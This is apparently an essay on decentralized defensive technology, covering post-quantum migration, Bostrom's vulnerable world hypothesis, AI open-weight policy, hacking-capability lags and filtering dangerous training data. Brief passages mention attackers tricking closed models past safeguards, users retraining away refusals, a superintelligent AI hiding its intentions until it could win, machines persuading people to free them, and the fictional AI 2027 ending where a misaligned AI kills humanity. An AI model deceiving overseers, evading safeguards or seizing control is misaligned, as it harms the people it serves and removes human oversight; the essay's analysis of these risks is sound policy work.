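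The companies are advising everyone to move to the lattice standards, which weakly suggests that they are worried about the older systems and don't know of a practical attack on the lattice ones. But the published lattice result and the usual fear of quantum computers might explain their statements just as well, and nobody has published a practical attack on RSA or elliptic curves at the key sizes in use.

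In either case, it makes sense to follow CIRG's advice to continue the transition, combine schemes with different mathematical foundations and design systems so that a broken scheme is easy to replace. The transition is most urgent for data that must stay secret for a long time, because spies can record encrypted data now and decrypt it later. The US government has given its agencies until the end of 2030 to protect key exchange in their most important systems and until 2035 for the rest, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

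### Three years of adoption

In November 2023, people used zero-knowledge proofs mainly in cryptocurrency. Tools for proving facts from a passport this way were still prototypes. World had scanned the irises of over two million people, and NIST's standards for lattice-based cryptography were still drafts. The US census had already used differential privacy on data from the whole country.

By late 2026 an ordinary phone can prove a fact from a passport or driving license within seconds, though few websites ask for such a proof. Many people's phones use homomorphic encryption, but only for small lookups. Post-quantum encryption has spread fastest because it needs no action from users. Cloudflare said in October 2025 that post-quantum encryption protected over half of the traffic it handles from human users, and Ryan notes that most browsers and web servers now support ML-KEM. The next large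 test for identity is in the European Union, where every member state must offer its citizens a digital wallet around the end of 2026. EU law encourages zero-knowledge proofs in these wallets but doesn't require them.

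## Do some dangerous technologies require surveillance of everyone?

Someone planning to kill millions won't volunteer a privacy-preserving proof. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom concluded that if technology made such plans easy to carry out, governments might have to watch everybody, the outcome that supporters of d/acc most want to avoid.

### The hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and gray ones, which do some harm or have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back. His argument has four steps:

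1. Technological development continues.
2. Sooner or later it produces something that makes the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless society leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition".
3. No milder remedy works against every such discovery.
4. The only general protection is therefore to leave that condition, by greatly strengthening preventive policing and global governance.

The first two steps make up the vulnerable world hypothesis. Bostrom considers it an open question, though he thinks nobody has good reason to be confident that it is false. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people (about 1.2 billion today) or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

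He uses the term "semi-anarchic default condition" for three features of today's world. Police can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose. Countries have no reliable way to solve their most serious shared problems. And people's motives vary so widely that a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

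| Type | How devastation happens | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody intends | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet |
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from household materials |
| 2a | Powerful states gain by using a devastating weapon | A nuclear war that whoever strikes first survives |
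| 2b | Many people gain from doing slight damage that adds up | Global warming several times worse than ours |

The case for surveillance of everyone depends mainly on Type 1. Governments can usually punish polluters after the fact, and stronger policing at home could make Type 2a worse. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars depended on states that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their citizens.

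### Why milder remedies might fail

Bostrom thinks stopping all research would itself be a catastrophe. Secrecy fails once somebody else makes the same discovery, and restricting materials fails if the ingredients are everywhere. Threats of punishment don't deter people who are willing to die. Developing protective technologies first can gain time, but it can't solve the problem if destruction stays easier than protection indefinitely.

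Governments could also try to reduce the number of people who want to destroy the world. If one person in a million does, there are about 8,000 of them. Bostrom guesses that halving the number would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how powerful the weapon would be. Suppose one attacker could kill anywhere from one million people to all eight billion, a range of 3.9 powers of ten, with every order of magnitude equally likely. Halving the number of attackers only matters if the weapon's power is within a factor of two of the level needed for devastation, which is true in at most 8 percent of cases.

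By the same arithmetic, a defense that halves the deaths from each attack would prevent devastation in at most 8 percent of cases, while one that cuts deaths a hundredfold could prevent it in up to half.

### The freedom tag

Bostrom uses the "freedom tag" to show what very strong preventive policing might look like. Everyone would wear one around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. If AI detected something suspicious, a "freedom officer" would check the footage and could question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Software would blur intimate body parts, and people and machines would monitor the officers for abuse. Encryption wouldn't prevent the surveillance, since the cameras could see what people type and read.

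Bostrom calculates that the system would take less than 1 percent of world GDP if it cost about $140 per person per year. For the 2019 population, the total would be about $1.1 trillion, which is slightly over 1 percent of that year's world GDP at market exchange rates and under 1 percent after adjusting for local prices.

False alarms are a bigger practical problem than cost. A system that caught all 8,000 would-be killers but wrongly accused one innocent person in a thousand would produce eight million innocent suspects, or a thousand for every would-be killer. Bostrom expects that after attackers had ruined a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every would-be killer. Even that ratio would require a system that wrongly accused at most one innocent person in 10,000.

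Bostrom argues that general protection against inventions that let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people would require worldwide surveillance, and that this reason for surveillance is only as strong as the hypothesis is likely. He doesn't recommend the tag, which he deliberately gave an Orwellian name, and he offers no overall verdict on whether the protection would be worth the danger. Critics often miss this, as a commenter pointed out in reply to the online essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*.

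He argues that the system would take years to build, but the warning might come only hours ahead, for instance if a blogger worked out how to misuse a newly published result. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", but suggests that a careful project in calm times might be safer than one that frightened governments launch in a crisis.

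### The danger from the watchers

Supporters of d/acc can reply that good defenses remove the vulnerability. Bostrom accepts that a vulnerable period ends once people can affordably prevent unacceptable damage, and he lists air filters and outbreak monitoring among the technologies to promote. His timing argument applies to these too, because filters also have to be in place before an attack, but an idle air filter can't be used to oppress people the way a surveillance system can.

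Those who run the surveillance may also be more dangerous than the people they watch. Weapons illustrate this better than Buterin's Covid examples. The Soviet Union had one of history's most intrusive secret police forces and also ran the largest known biological weapons program, which it expanded after signing the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Governments killed tens of millions of their own people in the 20th century, whereas Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult that sought weapons of mass destruction, killed 14 with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. However, it was very hard then for anyone but a state to kill on a large scale, so this record is a poor guide to what private attackers would do if mass killing became easier.

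The most serious objection is that the tyranny might never end. Dictatorships have fallen because officials changed sides, opponents organized in secret or foreign countries offered an alternative. A worldwide system of tags would remove most of these possibilities, and Bostrom himself warns that if the wrong people captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress". If a tyrant had a 1 percent chance each year of seizing the system, and nobody could take it back, the chance of permanent tyranny would reach 63 percent within a century. By contrast, devastation as Bostrom defines it could leave most people alive, and they might rebuild.

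### A weapon with no defense

Bostrom's main example of a black ball is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Suppose he had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. He couldn't have persuaded many colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why. If the government had closed every physics department, students would have wondered what the secret was, and some would have worked it out.

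D/acc offers almost nothing here. People could spread out into villages so that each bomb killed fewer of them. This would be a kind of decentralized defense, but they would have to give up cities. Supporters of d/acc can only argue that such a weapon is unlikely to exist.

Even with surveillance, the police would arrive too late to stop someone who could assemble a bomb at the kitchen table in a few minutes. Bostrom says the success of surveillance would depend on how long the preparations take, how visible they are and whether they look different from innocent activity. The freedom tag therefore suits a fairly narrow range of weapons that are easy enough for thousands of people to attempt but slow enough to make that the police can step in.

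### A pathogen with some defenses

Defense does much better against a contagious disease. In the earlier example, clean air, masks and staying home when infected would stop a disease like the original strain of Covid, no matter who released it. Police would have to stop almost every attempt to release one. If 8,000 people each tried to release a pathogen and police stopped 99.99 percent of the attempts, there would still be a 55 percent chance that at least one succeeded. To reduce that chance to 1 percent, police would have to miss no more than one attempt in 800,000.

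Bostrom adds that it would be unacceptable in this situation for even one country to leave its citizens unmonitored. Policing is therefore only as effective as the least vigilant of nearly 200 governments, while a country that cleans its air gets some protection whatever its neighbors do. Clean air also protects against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, which involve no plotter for police to catch.

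But the same defenses failed against a disease in which each case initially causes ten new infections, and they do little about infections that spread unnoticed for years. Until better equipment or faster vaccines fix those weaknesses, d/acc also needs some control over who can make such pathogens.

### Control without total surveillance

Governments can control some dangerous technologies without watching everyone. Nielsen (2023) recalls in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, knew of a crude bomb so simple that he refused to describe it. The main obstacle to building one is getting plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which governments can guard. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and no private group is known to have had one.

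Bostrom suggests something similar for biology. A few closely monitored companies would make DNA to order, so laboratories wouldn't need their own machines, and some laboratories would check the backgrounds of their staff. Limits on what AI models will explain can serve the same purpose. These controls work as long as an attack requires something rare, but they weaken as equipment gets cheaper and knowledge spreads.

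Governments could also watch fewer people. Bostrom mentions requiring tags only for "individuals of heightened concern". Most people would keep their privacy, but whoever decided who needed a tag would have enormous power.

Other proposals divide the watchers' power. Structured transparency can require several independent parties to consent before anyone sees the data. Bostrom imagines sending anonymized footage to 100 random citizens and forwarding it to the authorities only if at least ten think it needs investigation. If each citizen independently mistakes innocent footage for a threat 5 percent of the time, the panel forwards about 3 percent of innocent clips. At 10 percent, it forwards more than half. Such a panel would need careful testing, and it offers no protection if the government stops consulting it.

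### Recipes that anyone could follow

Nielsen calls cheap, simple instructions for something immensely destructive "recipes for ruin". To show how one could go unsuspected, he imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants have never seen fire because ordinary fires can't burn there. Then someone learns enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark. This ignites the sand, and the fire spreads because magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide. The example illustrates how knowledge alone could expose a civilization to a danger that had always been there, though Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry.

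Nielsen had written about two weeks earlier that d/acc seems very sensible if no such recipes exist. If they do exist, he considered it a good start that leaves out the main long-run problem of how to avoid discovering them. He thought ignorance was probably the only sensible way to govern them, but that it would be very hard to maintain, because someone has to know roughly what to avoid and anyone who warns others faces Szilard's dilemma.

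In his later notes, Nielsen explores "provably beneficial surveillance", meaning a system with very strong guarantees that it would detect catastrophic threats and leave people at least as free as they are now. He finds it encouraging that most existing surveillance systems have little outside oversight or competition, because that leaves obvious improvements to try. He also wonders why Apple, which knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about most East Germans, has done so little harm. Unlike Apple, though, a world police force could imprison people. Nielsen doesn't offer a design. He is extremely reluctant to accept ubiquitous surveillance and suspects that alternatives exist.

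### Philosophical criticisms

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to Bostrom's urn metaphor. Inventions build on one another, so he thinks researchers could map the possible technologies, identify the black balls and avoid developing them. Similarly, a good mechanic can repair a car without knowing every part, because he understands how groups of parts work together. Some mapping would surely help, but a detailed map of black balls is also what an attacker would most want. Bostrom notes that studying risks can create dangerous information.

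Ćirković also worries that surveillance would create more people who want to destroy the world. He names this effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards kill her father. A fictional example isn't evidence that the effect is real, and Bostrom's arithmetic limits how much harm it could do. If halving the number of attackers prevents devastation in at most 8 percent of cases, doubling it causes devastation in at most another 8 percent.

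Other critics worry about who gains power. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask whether policies against existential risk safeguard humanity or globalize power. Ćirković thinks they partly misunderstand Bostrom, whose measures become more intrusive only as the threat grows. In 2020, David Manheim proposed a "fragile world hypothesis" that growing complexity could make civilization collapse without any single dangerous invention. Surveillance would do little to prevent such a collapse, but spare capacity and local supplies might help.

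Nielsen points out that nobody can test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way, because it covers all possible future technologies. He also gave up his early view that the laws of physics and the current state of technology determine whether recipes for ruin exist. A germ causes a pandemic only if people lack immunity, and fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant buildings and a fire service. This dependence on defenses is the best philosophical support for d/acc, because it means that people can sometimes turn a black ball, a technology that destroys civilization by default, into a less harmful gray one.

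### What would change a fair reader's mind

Anyone who wants to build the surveillance system has to defend more claims than Bostrom does. They have to show that a weapon within reach of thousands of people is reasonably likely, that no affordable defense will be ready in time, that the monitors would catch nearly every attacker, and that the system is more likely to prevent a catastrophe than to cause a tyranny. The claim about catching attackers looks weakest, because even a few missed attempts could be catastrophic.

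Supporters of d/acc who always reject surveillance of everyone have to argue that every technology that could devastate civilization will either stay out of most people's reach or have a defense that can be ready first. Past success gives limited support for this claim, because it covers only the technologies people have already discovered.

Bostrom's argument for surveillance would be stronger if someone found a cheap way to cause mass destruction with common materials and there was no defense against it. Laser enrichment of uranium is an existing technology to watch. Bostrom wants to discourage research on it because it could produce bomb material with less energy and in a smaller plant. If it ever worked in a garage, governments could no longer rely on guarding bomb material.

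The same reader should move toward d/acc if trials in ordinary buildings showed that clean air and comfortable respirators could bring even a highly contagious disease below one new infection per case. Responsible scientists would publish that result but hide a recipe for mass destruction, so the lack of a published recipe is only weak evidence that none exists.

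## Can decentralized defense replace central control of dangerous AI capabilities?

Only a few organizations can afford to train the best AI models, so governments and companies can limit what those models do without watching everyone. These limits are far less intrusive than a freedom tag, but someone still has to decide how long they last and who holds the capability in the meantime.

One policy is to keep dangerous capabilities with a few trusted holders, as Anthropic and OpenAI do when they reserve their strongest hacking tools for approved defenders. Another is to let everyone have them, because attackers will get them eventually and defenders need them too. A compromise is to restrict each new capability briefly and build defenses in the meantime.

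Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI director, argued for the compromise in an April 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*. She objected to treating AI like nuclear weapons material. The first developer to reach a capability spends a great deal, but others can soon match it for much less, so a permanent ban would have to cover more and more people. Society does get an adaptation buffer, the time between a capability first appearing at the frontier and its becoming widely available. Toner wanted governments and companies to use that time to prepare.

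### How long the buffer lasts

The simplest way to estimate the buffer is to measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, since nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months on a general capabilities index. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates a longer lag for hacking, of four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

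In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The table compares it with GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model for hacking a month earlier. Most of the figures come from NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The closed models' average on the first test comes from iProUP.

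| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated network | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

On average, the leading closed models could run arbitrary code on the target using 20 of the 41 Chrome flaws. Kimi K3 couldn't do so with any of them. But it took over the whole simulated network in one of ten attempts, a few months after Mythos Preview did so in three of ten. The buffer was therefore short for occasional success against a small, undefended network, and it hadn't yet ended for the hardest browser attacks.

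These results may overstate the time defenders have. The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards, which the public can't do, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal may get more from a weaker model that cooperates than from a stronger one that refuses. Naam also points out that many current attackers don't use open-weight models, because they have learned to trick closed commercial models into ignoring their safeguards. In those cases the buffer ends before any open-weight model catches up.

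A buffer of four to seven months is long enough to distribute a finished defense but rarely long enough to build one. Organizations take about 55 days to install half of their urgent patches, which is well within the buffer. But the new American rule on DNA orders takes effect over 340 days, the first Covid vaccines took 11 months, and open-source maintainers would need about four years to fix the flaws Anthropic has already reported. For these slower defenses, Toner's policy works only if preparation starts well before the dangerous capability appears.

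The lag also gives defenders a lasting advantage. As long as closed models stay ahead, defenders who can use them have better tools than anything an attacker can download. This advantage disappears if everyone gets the same model on the same day, and it doesn't help defenders whom the companies turn away.

### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering restricting Chinese AI models, which include most of the best open-weight ones. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, used his first post on X to oppose a ban and share an open letter. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed the letter days later, after their absence drew attention. Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight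 model, didn't sign.

The letter, published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But the signatories argue that defenders need models with "comparable capabilities" to those of attackers. They also argue that closed models can fail or be broken into, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They want governments to help startups and researchers get computing power, and to avoid premature restrictions on open models.

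Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or open-weight models, so they would profit from the policy they recommend. Anthropic sells access to closed models and has the opposite interest. The argument about defenders is a good one, and the trouble that Hugging Face's responders had in using leading models during the July attack supports it. But it is mainly an argument for giving defenders access, which a closed model can also provide. Kimi K3's results suggest that open-weight models don't yet match the capabilities of closed ones. The main advantage of open-weight models is that a hospital with no connections in Silicon Valley can use one without asking permission, and nobody can later withdraw it.

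The letter also defends distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, though it accepts targeted measures against unlawful copying. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. If distillation helps open-weight developers catch up, allowing it shortens the buffer and strengthens Zvi Mowshowitz's objection that attackers can strike before defenders finish patching.

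In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten in August, the blogger Scott Alexander took neither side. He values open weights because they are the only kind of AI that a user can truly own, and he fears a future in which everyone else depends on permission from corporations. He also thinks open weights probably won't be sustainable, because anyone can retrain a model to undo its developer's training against hacking. But he opposes spending political effort on a ban now. He argues that governments prepare badly for disasters but react to them quickly, so he would press for early action only where waiting for the first "foreshock" would be too late.

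He thinks a takeover by a superintelligent AI meets that condition, because the AI would hide its intentions until it could win. He thinks hacking doesn't, because criminals might do billions of dollars of damage, but governments would act long before the internet collapsed. He applies the same reasoning to biology with less confidence. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and AI will make their attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack should warn the public first.

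Alexander himself worries that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody will attempt an attack during the warning period. Suppose AI doubles the deadliness of attacks every four months. Attacks would then go from twice to a thousand times as deadly in about nine doublings, or three years. If someone makes a serious attempt once every five years on average, the chance that those three years pass without one is 55 percent. If attempts come once a year, the chance falls to 5 percent. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier, and his argument depends heavily on that guess.

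A ban after the first attack would also come too late to stop people from using models already in circulation. That is tolerable for hacking, because defenders can keep repairing software, but much less so for a model that can help someone make a contagious pathogen.

Naam gave a more confident defense of wide access in a November interview. He considers AI an information technology, like the printing press and the internet, and rejects comparisons with nuclear weapons. He quotes Pope Alexander VI, who argued in 1501 that the Church had to keep full control of the presses because printing could spread evil books as well as useful ones. Naam was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and fears concentrated power more than misuse. He would like developers to use one another's models to check their own. He thinks competition among several closed laboratories is much safer than having a single one,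 and he regards open weights as a further protection.

The printing press is a good comparison for a model that explains things, but a poor one for a model that can carry out a network attack by itself, because a reader of a dangerous book still had to do the work. Naam says he would change his mind if he believed an AI model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction. So he and Alexander disagree partly about what AI will be able to do, as well as about freedom.

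### Limiting uses instead of users

In October, Moonshot tried to make a new model less dangerous to release with open weights. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cyber-related material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and from the practice tasks used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures. Moonshot planned to release the weights by November 4.

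Buterin supported the omission because it limits what a model can do and leaves everyone with the same model. The alternative is for a company to offer the full capability only to people it approves. According to iProUP, he fears that this would lead to intrusive surveillance and identity checks for every interaction with AI. People could become second-, third- or fourth-class citizens whose access depends on their credentials and nationality.

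That fear has some basis. The Indian Express also describes a Chinese proposal, made about a week before Moonshot's announcement, to ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and to restrict tools for discovering flaws. Export controls make access depend on a person's country, which is one of the outcomes Buterin wants to avoid.

Limiting uses also weakens defenders, which is easy to miss in Buterin's distinction. A model that is worse at finding flaws is less useful to both the thief and the programmer who wants to fix them. Limiting users can give defenders an advantage, because a company can give them a tool that it withholds from attackers. Buterin's preference for limiting uses is fairer and protects privacy better, but it gives up that advantage. It makes most sense for skills that help attackers much more than defenders, such as turning a known flaw into a working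 attack. Finding flaws is more useful to defenders, and d/acc requires a lot of it.

The omission was also fairly mild. Kimi K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor on the test, and the Turkish report *Ethereum kurucusundan yapay zeka uyarısı* cites Moonshot as saying that gains in general coding carry over to hacking despite the filtering. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried everything twice would succeed 96 percent of the time with the weakened model, more than the stronger version managed. But a model that fails once will often fail again for the same reason, so a second attempt would help less.

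### Could users put the skills back?

Developers usually make a model refuse dangerous requests by adding safeguards after it has learned the underlying skill, but people who download the weights can train those refusals away quite cheaply. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* contrasts this with Moonshot's method, which tries to prevent the model from learning the skill at all. Moonshot's published comparison covers the model as the company trained it, so it does not show what happens if users retrain the model.

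The best evidence on retraining comes from biology. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of the data they used to train models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did about as well as others on unrelated tasks. They also resisted retraining on as much as 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text that had been removed, far more than earlier safeguards could withstand. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

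Hacking ability is probably easier to restore than knowledge of pathogens. That knowledge consists partly of obscure facts that a model can't work out, whereas hacking relies on the same understanding of code that Moonshot deliberately kept. Public databases contain many thousands of documented flaws, and a computer can automatically check whether an attack works, so it is easy to train a model by trial and error.

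The model's size gives some protection. Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly 3 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.5 terabytes of memory at four bits each, many times what a personal computer has. Retraining the model takes even more memory. These requirements would stop most amateurs, but not a government and probably not a rich criminal group that can rent computers. Once one group had retrained the model, it could publish the result for everyone else.

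Developers can test for this before they release a model. In August 2025 OpenAI retrained its open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's closed o3 model. A similar test by outsiders would show how much time Moonshot's omission gains. Until someone publishes one, it is reasonable to assume the omission delays ordinary criminals and only slightly inconveniences well-equipped ones.

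### Plan C

The argument over trusted holders sharpened in November, when Buterin publicly disagreed with Alexander, a writer he counts among his heroes. Alexander had criticized a position he calls SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". On this view, companies that take the dangers of superintelligence seriously should stop building it even if their rivals carry on, their employees should quit, and worried governments should restrict AI whatever other countries do.

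Zvi Mowshowitz carefully summarizes Alexander's post, though he disagrees with much of it. Alexander prefers a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen. A large share of the good outcomes would then come from Plan C, his name for everything short of a global pause. Under Plan C, it matters a great deal whether the leading laboratories care about alignment, which means making an AI's goals match human values. If the most careful people quit those laboratories, they may make a pause more likely but make things worse if it never comes. Alexander therefore wants people to campaign for a pause while preparing for its failure.

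Mowshowitz agrees that the likely failure of Plan A is Alexander's strongest point. But he expects reasonable forms of SURA to help even under Plan C, and he rejects the excuse that someone else would build the dangerous thing anyway. They also report very different levels of confidence. Alexander puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 25 percent and gives a really good version of Plan C at least a 90 percent chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, told Alexander it was wild to expect one side to solve alignment alone with a lead of 6 to 12 months.

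In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) describes Plan C more narrowly. Under this plan, companies that care about alignment race to widen their lead, then pause together when AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent. They put all their effort into making one system safe and release it at the last possible moment before less careful companies catch up. Buterin says he has only medium confidence in his criticism, but he thinks the plan amounts to the same thing as openly nationalist calls to win the AI race, because in both cases a group decides that it is good and must therefore get there first.

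Buterin argues against Alexander by citing one of Alexander's own essays, *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons*. The essay distinguishes asymmetric weapons, which work better for people who are right, from symmetric ones, which work equally well for anyone. Debate is asymmetric because the side with the truth can usually find better evidence, while violence is symmetric. Buterin considers Plan C the opposite of the essay's ideals because any group convinced of its own goodness can adopt it, whether or not the group is right.

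That is why he expects the race described earlier, in which, EconoTimes reports, even a rival's weaker safeguards count as a threat. Such a race could happen even if nobody is lying. Suppose two laboratories are equally likely to finish first if they work at the same pace, but one that rushes alone is sure to win. Each believes the chance of a good outcome is 80 percent if it wins carefully, 65 percent if it wins in a hurry, and only 40 percent if its rival wins. The table shows one laboratory's estimate of the chance of a good outcome.

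| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The laboratory is careful | 60% | 40% |
| The laboratory rushes | 65% | 52.5% |

Each lab thinks it is better off rushing whatever the other does, so both rush, and both end up with odds they consider worse than if both had been careful. This happens because the labs distrust each other. If each gave its rival a 70 percent chance of handling superintelligence well, neither would gain by rushing.

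Alexander can fairly reply that the example doesn't help anyone who is already in a race. A careful laboratory that drops out leaves the outcome to a rival it trusts less. Plan C also includes a joint pause, which would solve the problem if the laboratories trusted one another enough to keep to it, but years of racing and secrecy do little to build that trust.

The plan's other weakness is that it needs the leaders to be far enough ahead to finish the safety work. AISI estimates that open-weight models are only four to seven months behind in hacking, and rival closed laboratories may be even closer. If the gap is similar for general capabilities, the careful laboratories would have only months to solve alignment, about as long as defenders have to install patches.

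EconoTimes also reports Buterin's complaint that the major laboratories' plans for sharing the benefits focus on their own countries and include no enforceable arrangement for the rest of the world. He presents SURA as one of several options for people who find frontier work too dangerous. They could also work only on projects with a clear social benefit, or leave the field quietly.

### Dividing a model among countries

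For the most powerful models, Buterin proposes an alternative he calls a "transparent sandbox", which would physically split a model's weights among several jurisdictions. A large model processes text through many layers in sequence, so three countries could, for example, each hold a third of the layers. Every request would then have to pass through all three, and each could refuse to process it. No company or government could run the model alone or secretly copy all of it.

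Splitting a model's weights among several holders would distribute control without distributing the capability, so it fits d/acc's aims better than a single trusted holder does. But it conflicts with open weights, since a model that anyone can download is no longer split. The scheme would have to begin during training, because a developer that already has the complete weights can keep a copy. The holders could still collude, or one could block the others for political reasons.

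Splitting the model would also slow it down. A model generates tokens one at a time, so if each pass through the three countries took 0.3 seconds, a 1,000-token answer would take five minutes. That delay might be acceptable for medical research, since many requests could run at once, but it would seriously handicap a security team responding to an intruder. Governments in a real race might refuse to accept it.

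### Where defense is enough, and where it isn't yet

When software has paid maintainers and automatic updates, defenders can probably cope with wide access to AI that finds its flaws, provided they get the tools a few months before attackers do. They can't yet cope when the flaws are in old routers, hospital scanners and water controls, because replacing or isolating those machines takes years and the head start lasts only months. Restricting access for longer would help there only if somebody paid for the replacements in the meantime.

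Restricting models would do little to stop AI persuasion, because AI's main advantage is the volume of messages it can produce, and people have already downloaded open-weight models capable of that volume. Community Notes can't reach private conversations, so these will stay exposed whether or not the next model is restricted.

D/acc depends most on restriction in biology, because existing defenses wouldn't stop the most contagious pathogens and most buildings lack them anyway. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training data hinders defenders fairly little here, since people can install air filters without knowing how to make a bioweapon. The experiments with filtered data also suggest that models can go through a good deal of retraining without regaining the omitted knowledge.

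D/acc can therefore replace permanent central control of some AI capabilities, but for hacking and biology it needs temporary restrictions first. Calling a restriction temporary means little unless someone says in advance what would end it. Two tests proposed earlier would serve this purpose. Restrictions on hacking capabilities would end once each stronger model finds few serious flaws in already repaired code, and restrictions on biological capabilities would end once ordinary buildings and available equipment can hold a highly contagious disease below one new infection per case. Well-maintained software might pass its test within a few years, but biological defense has no comparable schedule.

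## Would decentralized defense hold against a misaligned superintelligence?

A temporary restriction on dangerous AI skills only makes sense if people will still be in charge when it ends, which a superintelligence with its own goals might prevent. In his 2023 essay, Buterin conceded that his list of defenses did not yet address superintelligent AI, which he called "the big elephant in the room". He doubted that people would trust any single body to build it first, and he had doubts about the alternative that sounds most like d/acc.

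### A balance among many AIs

Supporters of "polytheistic AI" want many companies and people to develop many AIs, so that none becomes far more powerful than the rest. Buterin worried, based on his experience with Ethereum, that such a balance wouldn't last. The network runs on several competing programs, and its community tries to keep any one of them from running more than half of it. The share of the leading program, Prysm, fell from over 70 percent to under 45 percent only because people deliberately worked to reduce it.

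Superintelligent AIs would be harder to balance than Ethereum's programs, which could not stop the community from correcting an imbalance. An AI that can improve itself might pull ahead very quickly, and Buterin sees no force that could restore the balance once AIs are more powerful than people.

Even a stable balance might leave people as pets. When Buterin asked people to name a fictional future with superintelligence that they would want to live in, the most common answer was Iain Banks's Culture novels, where humans live comfortably for about 400 years while machines called Minds run everything. In Star Trek the computers still take orders, but he thinks competition would favor civilizations that let the machines decide. Machines that take orders might also persuade people to free them, which he compares to an adult who is legally the slave of an eight-year-old persuading the child to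 sign a release.

### Joining human minds to machines

Buterin preferred to build AI as an extension of human thinking. This could start with image editors in which an artist and an AI take turns revising a picture. Developers could also split an AI's planning, acting and perceiving into separate parts, with human feedback between them. Brain–computer interfaces would later cut the delay between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. Eventually people might upload their minds to computers and protect themselves with backups.

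He thought this path might be safer because people who give feedback at every step have less reason to hand all the planning to a machine. But his argument about competition also counts against it, because a faster connection doesn't make the brain faster. If an AI thinks a thousand times as fast as a person, each second its human partner spends thinking is like 17 minutes for the AI. Civilizations that leave the human out would then outperform those that don't, unless biology or uploading also speeds up human thought.

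The interfaces would also give hackers a way into people's minds. Buterin acknowledged this danger and wanted a security-focused open-source movement to lead their development. Merging with AI therefore depends on good cyber defense, and probably needs more time than a fast transition to superintelligence would allow.

### When both sides have advanced AI

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, follows a race between a fictional American AI company and its Chinese rival. In one of its two endings, the race continues and a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly through the major cities. Once almost everyone is infected, it triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors.

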